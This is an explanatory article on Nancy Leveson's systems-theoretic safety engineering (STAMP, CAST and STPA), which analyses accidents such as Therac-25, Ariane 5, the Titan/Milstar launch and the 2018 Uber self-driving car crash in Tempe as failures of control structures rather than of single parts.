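# Systems-theoretic safety engineering for self-driving cars and other robots

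## What does it mean to treat safety as a control problem?

Systems-theoretic safety engineering is a way of preventing accidents by studying how a whole system of machines, software, staff and managers stays within safe limits, whereas older methods study how the parts might break. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built the approach around an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Engineers apply the model through CAST, a method for explaining an accident that has happened, and STPA, a method for finding dangers before an accident happens. Engineers in aviation, defence and the car industry use STPA widely, according to Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, a 2026 paper that makes the case for it to the chemical industry. The approach is relevant to self-driving cars and other robots because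 their software makes decisions that a driver or operator used to make, and the people who remain mostly supervise.

### Accidents as chains of failures

Most hazard analysis starts from an older model in which an accident is a chain of events, each causing the next, and most of the events are failures, such as a part breaking or a person making a mistake. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a pressurised tank. Moisture corrodes the tank, the corrosion weakens the metal, the metal gives way under the operating pressure, and flying fragments injure someone. In this model, breaking the chain at any point prevents the injury, so an engineer can coat the metal, make the wall thicker, lower the pressure as the tank ages, or put up a mesh screen to catch the fragments. The engineer can also estimate how likely each event is and combine the estimates into a probability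 for the whole chain.

Leveson (2011) grants in *Engineering a Safer World* that this works well for a tank, but she objects that the chain leaves out some factors even there. A company short of money may never lower the pressure as planned, and changes to the plant may require people to work beside the tank while it is under pressure. Neither is an event that directly causes the next one, so neither fits naturally into the chain.

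Analysts also choose where the chain of events begins. In December 1984, a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, released a toxic gas that killed 2,000 people by conservative estimates. The Indian government blamed the improper cleaning of a pipe. A worker had washed it without the safety disk that backs up the valves in place, and water reached the chemical. But inserting the disk was the maintenance department's job, and the maintenance sheet did not mention it. A supervisor should have overseen the washing, but the company had abolished the position to cut costs. To save more money, managers had switched off the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool, and had then raised the temperature alarm's threshold from 11°C to 20°C accordingly. Leveson concludes, as the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen had before her, that almost any mistake can trigger an accident in a plant that has drifted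 this far toward danger. In her view, something else would have caused the release if this worker had not.

The choice of starting point for explaining an accident can lead to more deaths. In 1972 the cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 opened in flight near Windsor, Ontario, and the pilot barely saved the aircraft. Investigators wanted design changes, but the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, attributed the incident to the baggage handler who had closed the door and looked for a fix that would stop handlers from forcing it. Almost two years later the cargo door of a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened in flight near Paris, and 346 people died.

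### Reliability and safety

The chain-of-failures view assumes that a system made of reliable parts is safe. Reliability is the probability that a thing does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents. A system can have either without the other, as an old type of railway signal shows. A cable held up the signal's weighted arm, so that if the cable broke, the arm dropped to "stop". A signal with a bad cable is unreliable, because it stops trains for no reason, but it is safe. Conversely, a signal that always obeys its lever is reliable, but if the signalman can pull the lever while another train is standing on the line ahead, the signal will sooner or later help to cause a collision.

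Accidents can also happen when every part is working. Leveson and Thomas describe a car-rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled them, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. Software mostly contributes to accidents in the same way, by doing what its designers intended in a situation they had not foreseen.

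Leveson says a part fails only when it does not meet its requirements. In this sense the anti-theft device that disabled cars on the ferry did not fail, and the problem came from the combination of device and ferry. Someone could use "failure" for any bad outcome, including this one, but the usual remedy for failure is a more reliable part, and a device that disabled cars more reliably would not have helped.

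### Constraints and the control loop

Safety is what systems theorists call an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system and arises from how the parts interact. An aircraft's weight, by contrast, can be found by adding up the weights of its parts. Leveson's 2004 paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, which set out STAMP, gives the example of a valve. An engineer can test the valve on a bench to learn how reliable it is, but nobody can say whether it is safe without knowing the plant around it.

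A loss is an outcome that the people concerned will not accept, such as a death, an injury or a destroyed machine. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. For example, driving too close to the car in front is a hazard. It usually causes no harm, but if the car in front brakes hard, the cars collide, which is a loss. The engineer cannot control the other driver, but can limit the system's own behaviour by requiring the car to keep at least a certain distance. Such a limit is called a safety constraint. In STAMP, accidents happen because the people and machinery responsible for enforcing safety constraints fail to do so. Broken parts are one of several possible causes of that failure.

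Some constraints need no controller, such as the one that the weights on the signal arm enforce by gravity. Most do need one, and Leveson uses the feedback loop from control engineering to describe how it works. In the simplest case, a home thermostat is the controller, the room is the controlled process, switching the heater on or off is the control action, and the temperature sensor supplies the feedback. The controller uses feedback to update its process model, which is its estimate of the state of the process, and chooses actions based on that model. A thermostat's model is little more than one stored temperature, which it compares with its setting. A computer's model is a set of variables, and a person's is a belief, or mental model. Control theory requires any controller to have a goal, a means of acting on the process, a model of it, and a way of observing it.

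Suppose the owners of a house go away for a hard winter, set the heating to 12°C so that the pipes won't freeze, and leave a lamp on just below the thermostat. The sensor correctly measures the air around it at 20°C. In the thermostat's process model, the whole house is at 20°C, so the heater stays off. At the other end of the house, the temperature drops below zero, and a pipe freezes and bursts. The sensor, thermostat and heater all worked to specification, but the process model was wrong because its feedback came only from the air warmed by the lamp.

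People in charge of machines go wrong in the same way. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, and 193 passengers and crew died. Her captain had ordered her to sail with the bow doors open. The crewman whose job was to close them was asleep in his cabin, and the first officer, who would normally have stayed to check, had gone up to the wheelhouse early to keep to the timetable. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse, and it had no indicator light to show their position. He had a goal, a means of acting and a model of the ship, but no way of observing the one thing that mattered, and the model was wrong. (The hazard alone was not enough for the loss. A few years earlier a sister ship had crossed from Dover with her bow doors open and arrived without incident.)

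The captain's order was an unsafe control action, meaning one that leads to a hazard in its context. Leveson distinguishes four kinds. A controller may give an action that creates a hazard, fail to give one that safety requires, give one too early or too late, or stop one too soon or continue it too long. A sound order can also fail at a lower level of the system, when nobody carries it out.

### Managers and regulators as controllers

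The captain could not have installed the missing light that day. Companies decide on equipment, timetables and crewing, and they answer to regulators. Leveson therefore treats managers and officials as controllers too, each with their own control loop, and calls the whole hierarchy the control structure. People at each level impose constraints on the level below and need feedback on whether those constraints hold. A refinery manager acts through work instructions, training and staffing, and gets feedback from audits and incident reports. The manager's process model covers how well the staff are trained and how well they maintain the safety equipment, and it can be as wrong as the captain's. Legislators act through laws and get feedback from hearings, government reports and accidents. Leveson draws one such hierarchy for developing a system and another for operating it, with communication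 between the two, because a manufacturer has to tell operators what conditions the design assumes, and operators have to report how the system performs.

For organisations, she adds three ordinary management terms. Responsibility is what a controller must ensure, and authority is the set of control actions it may take. Accountability works at least partly through feedback. In these terms, a safety officer who must prevent a hazard but may not stop the work has responsibility but lacks the control action to meet it.

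Leveson's analysis of the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, covers every level of control. Operators were restarting the plant after a short maintenance stop and had to warm the reactors with liquid ethylbenzene. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst pellets inside and formed gas. An automatic protection system closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out, which also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor blew up. The protective equipment worked as designed until the vessels gave way.

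The operators added heat when the reactor was already too hot, and they did not use the manual trip switches. Their process model explains these actions, which look blameworthy in hindsight. They had no training in start-up, they expected alarms and pressure swings at that stage, and their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising, so they thought the reactor was starting too slowly. Like the plant's designers, they believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. Managers had assigned the start-up to people without the qualifications required by the plant's own safety report, and no safety engineer had reviewed the work instructions, which the operators wrote themselves. The regulators, short of resources, checked once a year that the right procedures existed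 on paper, made a few spot checks, and let pass conduct that they might have treated as violations.

Part of this account is conjecture, as Leveson admits. She worked from the Dutch Safety Board's report, which explains the accident in terms of failures. The report doesn't explain, for instance, why the automatic control system gave operators so little help during start-up. Someone would have had to ask the designers at the time.

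### Three levels of cause

Leveson sorts the causes of an accident into three levels. The lowest level is the events, or "what" happened. The middle level is the conditions that let the events occur, or the "who" and "how". The highest level is the systemic factors, or the "why", such as production pressure, complacency or poor reporting.

On the *Herald*, the events were the open doors and the first officer's early return to the wheelhouse. The conditions included his wish to stay on schedule and a loading ramp at Zeebrugge that could not reach the upper car deck at high spring tides, so the crew had to flood the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. The systemic factors were commercial. The owner needed ships that loaded and accelerated quickly to stay competitive, and its managers pressed the officers to keep strictly to the timetable.

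Leveson expects correcting systemic factors to bring the widest benefit, because the same factors recur across a company or an industry, whereas events are usually specific to one accident and conditions recur in a limited number. But systemic factors are harder to link to a particular accident. Ferries under commercial pressure arrive safely every day, so it takes more argument to show that pressure caused this one to capsize than to show that open doors did. The analyst also still has to decide how far up to draw the control structure and which parts of it to study closely. This leaves some of the judgement that Leveson objects to in event chains, although the analyst now has to look above the operator before stopping.

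### Where the approach came from

Engineers adopted systems theory after the Second World War to deal with machines too complicated to understand one part at a time. They first used it in the missile and early-warning programmes of the 1950s and 1960s. In the same period, American aerospace engineers founded a discipline called System Safety, based on the same ideas. Leveson presents her work as a return to that discipline after decades in which reliability engineering had displaced it.

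Leveson also drew on Rasmussen, whose *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) asked whether adequate models existed of how accidents happen in a society of rapid technical change and aggressive competition. The paper described risk management as the work of several levels of people, from legislators through managers and work planners to system operators. Rasmussen and Svedung later modelled the upper levels as a hierarchy of control, but they still used chains of events within each level and concentrated on operations. Leveson extended the idea of control to the machine itself and gave the design process as much weight as operations. Her 2011 book developed the methods at length. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) lists three other widely used systems methods for analysing accidents: HFACS, FRAM and AcciMap, which comes from Rasmussen's work.

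STAMP is a model of why accidents happen, and engineers need a procedure to apply it. After a loss, investigators use CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) to find out why the existing controls, from the machine up to the regulator, did not prevent it. Before any loss occurs, designers use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to identify the unsafe control actions a system might produce and the circumstances that could lead to them. They can begin while the system is still a concept and has no parts whose failures they could count.

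## Why can software that works as specified still cause an accident?

Methods that count failures handle software worse than any other part of a machine. Leveson argues that nobody can tell whether a program is safe by examining it without the hardware it controls and the organisation that develops and runs it. In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, she calls it misguided to give a software component a safety level without considering a particular use, as some international standards did. The evidence is better for some steps of her argument than for others.

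### From correct code to an unsafe machine

Valves corrode and stick. An engineer can test a thousand of them, count how many stick within a year, and predict roughly how the next one will do. This method doesn't work for software, because instructions do not corrode and any flaw is in every copy from the first day. Leveson therefore holds that software does not fail unless the computer running it fails, which is rare today.

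Some programs get worse the longer they run, but this is unusual. In 1991 a Patriot missile battery missed an incoming Scud, which hit an American barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The battery's software had a flaw from the start, a small rounding error that grew as it ran, so restarting it would have helped. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* reviews 55 software incidents between 1962 and 2023, nearly all in aerospace. Among those where the software gave a wrong output, Prokop judged that a restart would have cured only the Patriot's error.

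Software that causes an accident is usually still running and doing what its programmers wrote. The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software treated a stray sensor signal as contact with the ground and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. In the incidents Prokop studied, the software produced wrong output in 85% of cases and no output in only 15%. A simple timer can raise an alarm when a program stops responding, but wrong output is harder to catch because it arrives on time and in the right format.

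Whether a software output is safe depends on the machine and its surroundings. The Ariane 5 rocket used navigation software from its predecessor, Ariane 4. One calculation converted a number into a format too small for large values, and the programmers had left it unprotected to save computing time. This was safe on Ariane 4 because analysis had shown that the number could not physically get that large. Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory on which the number did exceed the limit, and the rocket was lost on its first flight in 1996. Easterbrook (2005) lists the decisions that kept the problem from being caught. Engineers thought it unwise to change software that had worked well, nobody gave the navigation unit's developers the Ariane 5 trajectory, and full integration testing seemed too difficult or expensive. The calculation was not needed in flight. It belonged to a pre-launch alignment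 routine that kept running for a while after lift-off in case of a late hold in the countdown.

Someone reading the Ariane code line by line could have found the unprotected conversion, but would have needed to know the trajectory to tell whether it mattered. *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight* defines verification as checking that a product meets its specification, and validation as checking that it can do its job where people will use it. Code inspection is mostly verification. If the specification is wrong or incomplete, even a perfect inspection will miss the error. Wetherholt and Berens make a similar point in *Putting Safety in the Software*, where they call software a "co-system" that can't be separated from the whole.

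### How many software accidents come from requirements?

Leveson writes that most software-related losses today result from errors in the requirements, the statement of what the software must do. Either the developers assumed something wrong or incomplete about the machine, or they did not provide for some state it could get into. She cites her own book and work by Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in support.

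Lutz's *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (1993) examined 87 safety-related software errors from the Voyager spacecraft and 122 from Galileo. For each error, Lutz identified the fault in the program, the human mistake that caused it, and the weakness in the development process that made the mistake likely. In about half the errors, a function was present but behaved incorrectly, most often because someone had misunderstood the requirements. Errors in the interfaces between the software and other components came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, typically the programmers and the systems engineers. Lutz concluded that safety-related errors start earlier in development than other errors, in inadequate requirements more than in design.

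This is good evidence about errors, but all of them were found during integration and system testing, before the software had caused any loss. A NASA spacecraft team later got a similar result from its own development problems. NASA (2013) attributed most of 130 root causes to poor understanding of what a function or interface required, not to coding.

Lutz and Mikulski examined the 189 most critical in-flight problem reports from seven spacecraft in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*. Engineers changed the flight software in response to 44 of them. Fifteen of the changes affected only the code, nine corrected the design logic, and eleven added a new requirement. The rest included faulty patches and unclassified cases. None of the eleven new requirements resulted from an error in an existing one. Seven dealt with rare events, such as a cloud of debris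 that kept one spacecraft from determining its position, and four compensated for hardware problems, such as a damaged solar panel. Lutz and Mikulski took the absence of such errors as a sign that testing had already removed most of them, and they saw no easy way for developers to have foreseen the new requirements.

In *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski looked at 326 test reports from the Mars Exploration Rovers and found that 65 involved a new or misunderstood requirement. In some cases, the software was right but surprised people. One tester sent commands to a component that was switched off and expected it to reject them, but it carried them out when it restarted, as required. In flight, an operator with the same misunderstanding could do real harm.

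Of these studies, Prokop's review of 55 incidents comes closest to a count of actual accidents, though some were only close calls or delays. In 40% of the incidents, adding code would have averted the problem. Prokop hesitates to call every one of these a requirements error. In 2007 the computers of several F-22 fighters crashed as the aircraft crossed the international date line, and Prokop doubts that anybody writes requirements detailed enough to mention it. A realistic test might have been a better way to find the problem. Traditional programming mistakes accounted for 18% of the incidents (the paper's abstract gives 16%). Better figures may not exist, partly because investigators often stop too soon. In several spacecraft accident reports, Leveson found that investigators had implicated the software without looking into how it was developed.

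So "most" holds for errors that engineers catch in testing, but nobody has shown that it holds for losses. The argument against judging software on its own requires only that some dangerous behaviour can't be detected from the code alone, and Ariane 5 shows this.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Prokop's table lists four deaths and two lasting injuries. The standard account is Leveson and Clark Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

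The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, which absorbed most of the energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each kind of treatment. The hazard was that the strong beam could come on while the turntable was in the wrong position. The earlier Therac-20 prevented this with separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. The manufacturer, AECL, left some of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software to check the turntable.

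In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray for a patient who needed electrons, then went back and corrected it. The program took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and missed edits begun and finished within that time. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam stayed at X-ray strength. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain, and a reading that suggested an underdose. Operators were used to frequent minor stops, so this one pressed the key to proceed, and the beam hit the patient again. Leveson and Turner report estimates that the patient received roughly a hundred times the prescribed dose.

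An accident in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause. While the operator was setting up, the program kept adding one to a counter, and any nonzero value meant the turntable still needed checking. The counter could not hold a number above 255, so every 256th addition returned it to zero. The operator pressed "set" at one of those moments, so the program skipped the check and the beam came on with the turntable out of place.

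These are coding errors, and Prokop classes the Therac-25 as one. The case is useful for Leveson's argument because the Therac-20 had the same editing flaw as the Therac-25 in Tyler. At the University of Chicago, students learning on a Therac-20 kept blowing its fuses with unusual entries, but they overdosed nobody because the hardware stopped the beam. A reviewer who saw only the software could not have told that the flaw would be lethal in the Therac-25 and only a nuisance in the Therac-20.

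AECL's organisation made the flaw more dangerous. Its 1983 safety analysis was a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of faults that could produce a given accident. The analysts left out programming errors, arguing that testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. They assumed that computer errors come from faulty hardware or random electrical noise, and they put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, with no justification that Leveson and Turner could find. Software does not wear out, but Leveson takes this as a reason to analyse it by another method rather than ignore it.

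After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the problem. They suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position, redesigned it, and claimed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. When the hospital in Tyler asked about earlier accidents the next year, AECL replied that it knew of no overexposures. The hospital's physicist and the operator found the editing flaw by repeating the keystrokes until the malfunction recurred. In control-structure terms, AECL received feedback from hospitals but did not update its process model or pass the reports on to other users. The eventual remedy included hardware protection independent of the software.

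### The Titan/Milstar launch

On 30 April 1999 a Titan IV rocket with a Centaur upper stage lifted off from Cape Canaveral carrying a Milstar military communications satellite. The satellite cost about $800 million and the launcher $433 million. Leveson traces the loss to one wrong number and follows it through every organisation that could have caught the error.

The Centaur's navigation unit ran two programs. One, by Honeywell, measured the vehicle's position and motion, and the other, by the prime contractor, Lockheed Martin, used those measurements to steer. Honeywell's program filtered the roll rate, the speed at which the vehicle turns about its long axis, so that the Centaur would not react to fuel sloshing in the satellite. One constant in the filter should have been −1.992476, but an engineer entered its exponent as zero instead of one, so the flight tape had −0.1992476.

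With that constant, the filter reduced every roll rate to zero or nearly zero. The steering program used the zero as its model of the vehicle and issued commands that made the Centaur roll back and forth. Fuel sloshed in the tanks, the main engine shut down at the wrong time, and the small thrusters used almost 85% of their propellant in an attempt to steady the vehicle after the first burn. The Centaur tumbled through the rest of the flight and released the satellite into an orbit of 549 by 3,347 miles instead of the intended orbit 22,300 miles up.

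The engineer had retyped the value in February 1999. A memo from December 1997 gave the location of an electronic file with the filter constants, but the file was no longer there. The engineer, who had to merge more than 700 constants from many sources, started from another file and changed five filter values by hand. No documented procedure covered this work, and the engineer's supervisor did not check the entries. Several other groups could then have found the mistake.

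| Who checked | What they checked | Why the error got through |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer responsible for the filter design | Printed constants against the original memo | The two lists wrote the numbers in different formats |
| Lockheed Martin quality assurance | Signatures on the sign-off report | Nobody in the group looked at the values |
| Lockheed Martin test laboratory | The two programs working together | The simulation used the correct design values, not those on the tape |
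| Analex in Denver, the independent checker | Number formats and ranges, and the steering software | Staff compared the wrong number with itself, and simulated with default values |
| Analex in Cleveland | The autopilot's design | The design report contained the correct value |
| Launch crew | The gyroscopes, on launch day | The checking program used default values |

Both laboratories could have run their simulations with the real constants, and either would have found the error. During corporate mergers, Lockheed Martin had lost the knowledge that the equipment could do this. Analex's engineers believed their simulation would not exercise the filter enough. The quality assurance staff had rated the constants as low risk because they had caused no trouble on earlier launches.

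A week before the launch, staff at Cape Canaveral noticed that the roll rates were much lower than expected. A guidance engineer left a voice mail for the designers in Denver and emailed a supervisor who was on holiday. The designers and the supervisor agreed that a newly loaded tape explained the change. Nobody in Denver asked to see the data, and no formal channel required them to. At a higher level, the Air Force was moving from "oversight" of its contractors to "insight" without having defined the difference. It had cut the launch staff without saying what those who stayed should monitor, and officials had approved a verification plan that never covered the constants actually used in flight. Lockheed Martin's systems engineers had kept the filter for consistency, although it was unnecessary.

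Leveson acknowledges that she had to infer parts of the control structure and that complacency among the launch crew is a guess. The Air Force's accident board, without using STAMP, had already blamed the process of developing, testing and checking the software. The case therefore supports her view of software better than it supports the need for her model.

### Why spare computers do not help

Engineers protect against worn parts by adding spares, since two pumps rarely wear out at the same moment, but two computers that run the same program on the same data will give the same wrong answer. Ariane 5 carried a backup navigation unit that ran the same software as the active one. The designers had assumed that any fault would be a random hardware error, so they programmed the active unit to shut down after a fault and let the backup take over. When an overflow shut down the active unit, the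 same overflow had already shut down the backup.

A natural improvement is to have separate teams write separate versions of the software. If each of two versions gives a wrong answer on one input in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong together on one input in a million. In 1990, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson tested whether such errors are independent, using a set of programs that different people had written from one specification. According to Prokop, several versions failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict, and the researchers thought that using different programming languages would make little difference. Other evidence would be useful because Leveson took part in the study, though its result is about programs and not her accident model. The aviation software standard DO-178C, as quoted by NASA (2022), claims only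 that separate versions may avoid some sources of common error.

If a specification omits a situation, teams writing separate versions of the software from it will all omit that situation too, unless one of them thinks of it. In that situation, the chance that both versions are wrong is close to the chance that one is wrong. Prokop found no incident caused by a compiler, a programming language or an operating system, and concludes that a backup should start from different requirements and have its own tests.

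A backup that doesn't depend on the software can work well. The Therac-20's interlocks did not rely on the software's record of the turntable's position, so they stopped the beam whatever the program did. NASA's software rules, which the same 2022 presentation quotes, forbid any design in which a single software event can trigger an identified hazard. The rule covers only identified hazards, though, because engineers can't build an interlock against a danger nobody has thought of.

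### Does software fail?

Reliability engineers have a good argument that software can fail. A flaw in a program is permanent, but the inputs that trigger it arrive more or less at random. Suppose a program gives a wrong result in a fraction *p* of the situations it handles, and these situations come independently and in a stable mix. The chance that it handles *n* of them without a wrong result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as it would be for a switch that sticks on a fraction *p* of its uses. Testers can estimate *p* by drawing test cases from the same mix.

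The Yakima flaw fits this description. The counter was deterministic, but operators pressed the button at moments unrelated to its value, so about one press in 256 would have skipped the check. The chance of 100 presses without a skip is (255/256)¹⁰⁰, or about 68%. A hospital could have used the machine for weeks without a skipped check, and most skips would have done no harm because the turntable was in the right place anyway. AECL's analysts were wrong to leave errors of this kind out of their probability estimates.

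However, the rate *p* depends on the mix of inputs as well as the program, so it does not carry over when the mix changes. The Ariane navigation software never had this overflow on Ariane 4, but it did within a minute on the first flight of Ariane 5. A measured rate also depends on what the testers count as a wrong result. If they compare the output with the specification, the component that executed its stored commands on restarting passes the test every time. They can instead count every dangerous outcome in the complete machine, and the estimate will then include failures caused by missing requirements. But in that case they are measuring the machine in its surroundings, which is what Leveson asks for.

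The reliability engineers are also right that checks on single components remain necessary, and the Titan loss is their best example. Comparing the value on the tape with the value in the memo, in the same number format, would have saved the mission. Leveson writes that neither program failed, because each correctly processed the data it received, but this is true only if the constant is not part of the software. The specification called for −1.992476, the tape had a different value, and by Leveson's own definition a part that does not meet its requirements has failed. Prokop classes the incident as a programming error. STAMP allows for component failures as one cause among several, so conceding this one does little to weaken Leveson's argument. Her stronger point is that only one person compared the constants on the tape with the design, by eye, and that neither laboratory ran a simulation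 with them, which is a fault in how the organisations divided the work.

Whether to use the word "fail" for software is mostly a matter of definition. The practical disagreement is about when evidence about a program still applies. While the machine and its use stay the same, a failure rate from testing is real evidence, and careful checks of code and data will remove real dangers. If an engineer moves the program to another machine, or the machine meets conditions that nobody listed, the old failure rate and inspection are no longer enough to determine whether it is safe. This happens whenever a self-driving car enters a new city, even if its code has not changed.

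## How does a systems analysis explain the 2018 Uber crash?

By the spring of 2018, Uber's self-driving test cars had driven one 11.2-mile route through Tempe, Arizona, about 50,000 times. On the evening of 18 March, one of them struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car. Nearly all the facts below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Investigators found no mechanical defect, and the driving system had logged no sensor or system failure on the trip.

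### The steps of CAST

Leveson's *CAST Handbook* (2019) divides an analysis into five steps. The analyst first gathers the basic facts, including the loss, the hazard that led to it and the safety constraint that should have prevented the hazard. The second step is to draw the control structure that existed at the time. In the third, the analyst asks what each controller did or did not do, and why that seemed right to the people involved. The fourth step looks for flaws in the whole structure, such as poor coordination or a gradual increase in risk. The last step is to recommend changes and arrange feedback on whether they work.

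Older versions of CAST divide the work differently. MIT (IC)3's *Cyber Safety* (2015), which used CAST to study the loss of customer data at the retailer TJX, has nine steps, including separate steps for coordination and change over time. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has begun to apply the method to incidents involving AI in *CAST for AI Systems* (2025).

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warns against several habits, including hindsight, a focus on blame and the search for a single root cause. Asking why an action seemed right guards against them. Finding a root cause gives people an illusion of control. They fix the symptom, usually an operator's error or a technical fault, but not the process that produced it, and then have the same accident again.

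### The hazard and the last six seconds

The loss at Tempe was Herzberg's death. The hazard was that the car came too close to a person in its path to stop in time. The safety constraint is that the car and its operator together must notice anyone in or entering the car's path and slow down or steer away soon enough. This constraint has to hold wherever the person crosses and however carelessly, because a hazard is defined by assuming worst-case surrounding conditions. Herzberg had taken methamphetamine, which the NTSB thought had possibly impaired her judgement, and she was breaking Arizona law by crossing there. Those facts help explain why she was on the road, but the constraint still applied.

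The car's log records how the driving software interpreted her.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still and driving along the next lane by turns |
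| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; a one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The hold ends; an alarm sounds and a gentle slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Bicycle | The operator turns the wheel |

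The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from the usual goal of objects in its class, such as a vehicle keeping to its traffic lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. An unknown object had no goal, so the software assumed it was standing still. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road from left to right. Any two of her positions a second apart would have indicated this, but the software kept discarding the earlier one as her classification changed.

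Uber's software never classified the victim as a pedestrian, and even if it had, that might not have been enough to predict that she would cross. The software was not designed to assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could predict such a crossing only from a person's observed movement, and only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

Uber also delayed emergency braking deliberately. It defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² in each second. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second to give itself time to check that the danger was real, or the operator time to take over. It did not alert the operator when the second began. If the danger remained afterwards, the software braked up to its limits, but only if that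 would prevent the collision. If it would not, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

By a rough calculation, the one-second hold used up almost 19 of the roughly 22 metres the car had left before impact. A car travelling at speed *v* with steady deceleration *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/2*a*. When the hold began, the car was moving at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact, based on the logged speeds. At the software's limit of 7 m/s², it needed 27 metres to stop. At 9 m/s², which the Tempe police measured as the car's capability on that road, it needed about 21 metres, so it could barely have stopped in time even if the brakes had reached full force instantly.

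Removing the hold would not have saved Herzberg by itself. Because the software limited how fast braking could increase, it needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to 7 m/s², and the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. The more important period was the four seconds before the hold, when the software had detected her but predicted that she would stay out of the car's path.

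### The control structure

The test programme belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which had fitted its own driving system to a Volvo XC90. The table lists the controllers that could have enforced the constraint.

| Controller | What it had to ensure | How it could act | Its sources of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | The car avoids everything on its route | Steering, throttle, limited braking | Lidar (laser ranging), radar, cameras |
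| Volvo's collision-avoidance system | The car warns its driver and brakes before a collision | Alarm, brakes | Its own radar and camera |
| Operator | Someone takes over when the software cannot cope | Wheel, pedals, cut-off knob | View of the road, a tablet, alarms |
| Uber's engineers | The car's design keeps to the constraint | Code, limits, choice of which systems run | Recorded drives, events that operators flagged |
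| Uber's managers | Testing on public roads is acceptably safe | Staffing, training, rules, discipline | Cabin video, colleagues' reports, incident records |
| State of Arizona | Testing does not endanger other road users | Executive orders, suspension | No required reports on tests with an operator in the car |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Vehicles meet federal safety standards | Standards, guidance, recalls | Voluntary safety reports from developers |

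### Why each decision seemed right

The driving software had plenty of feedback from its sensors, which tracked Herzberg until the impact, whereas the captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* lacked feedback about the bow doors. The software still had a wrong process model because it kept rebuilding the model without her earlier positions.

The Volvo XC90 leaves the factory with an alarm and automatic brakes that can respond to pedestrians, but they switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo's radars and Uber's worked on the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brake unit had no rule for choosing between two commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, in 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. The car braked 1.4 seconds before impact and missed her in 17 of them, because it slowed enough for her to get clear. In the other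 three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its model assumed ideal sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, supports it. In that test, a standard XC90 approached a dummy pushing a bicycle and either avoided it or slowed down significantly. Uber later resolved these conflicts by moving its radars to another frequency and working out with Volvo which system should have priority.

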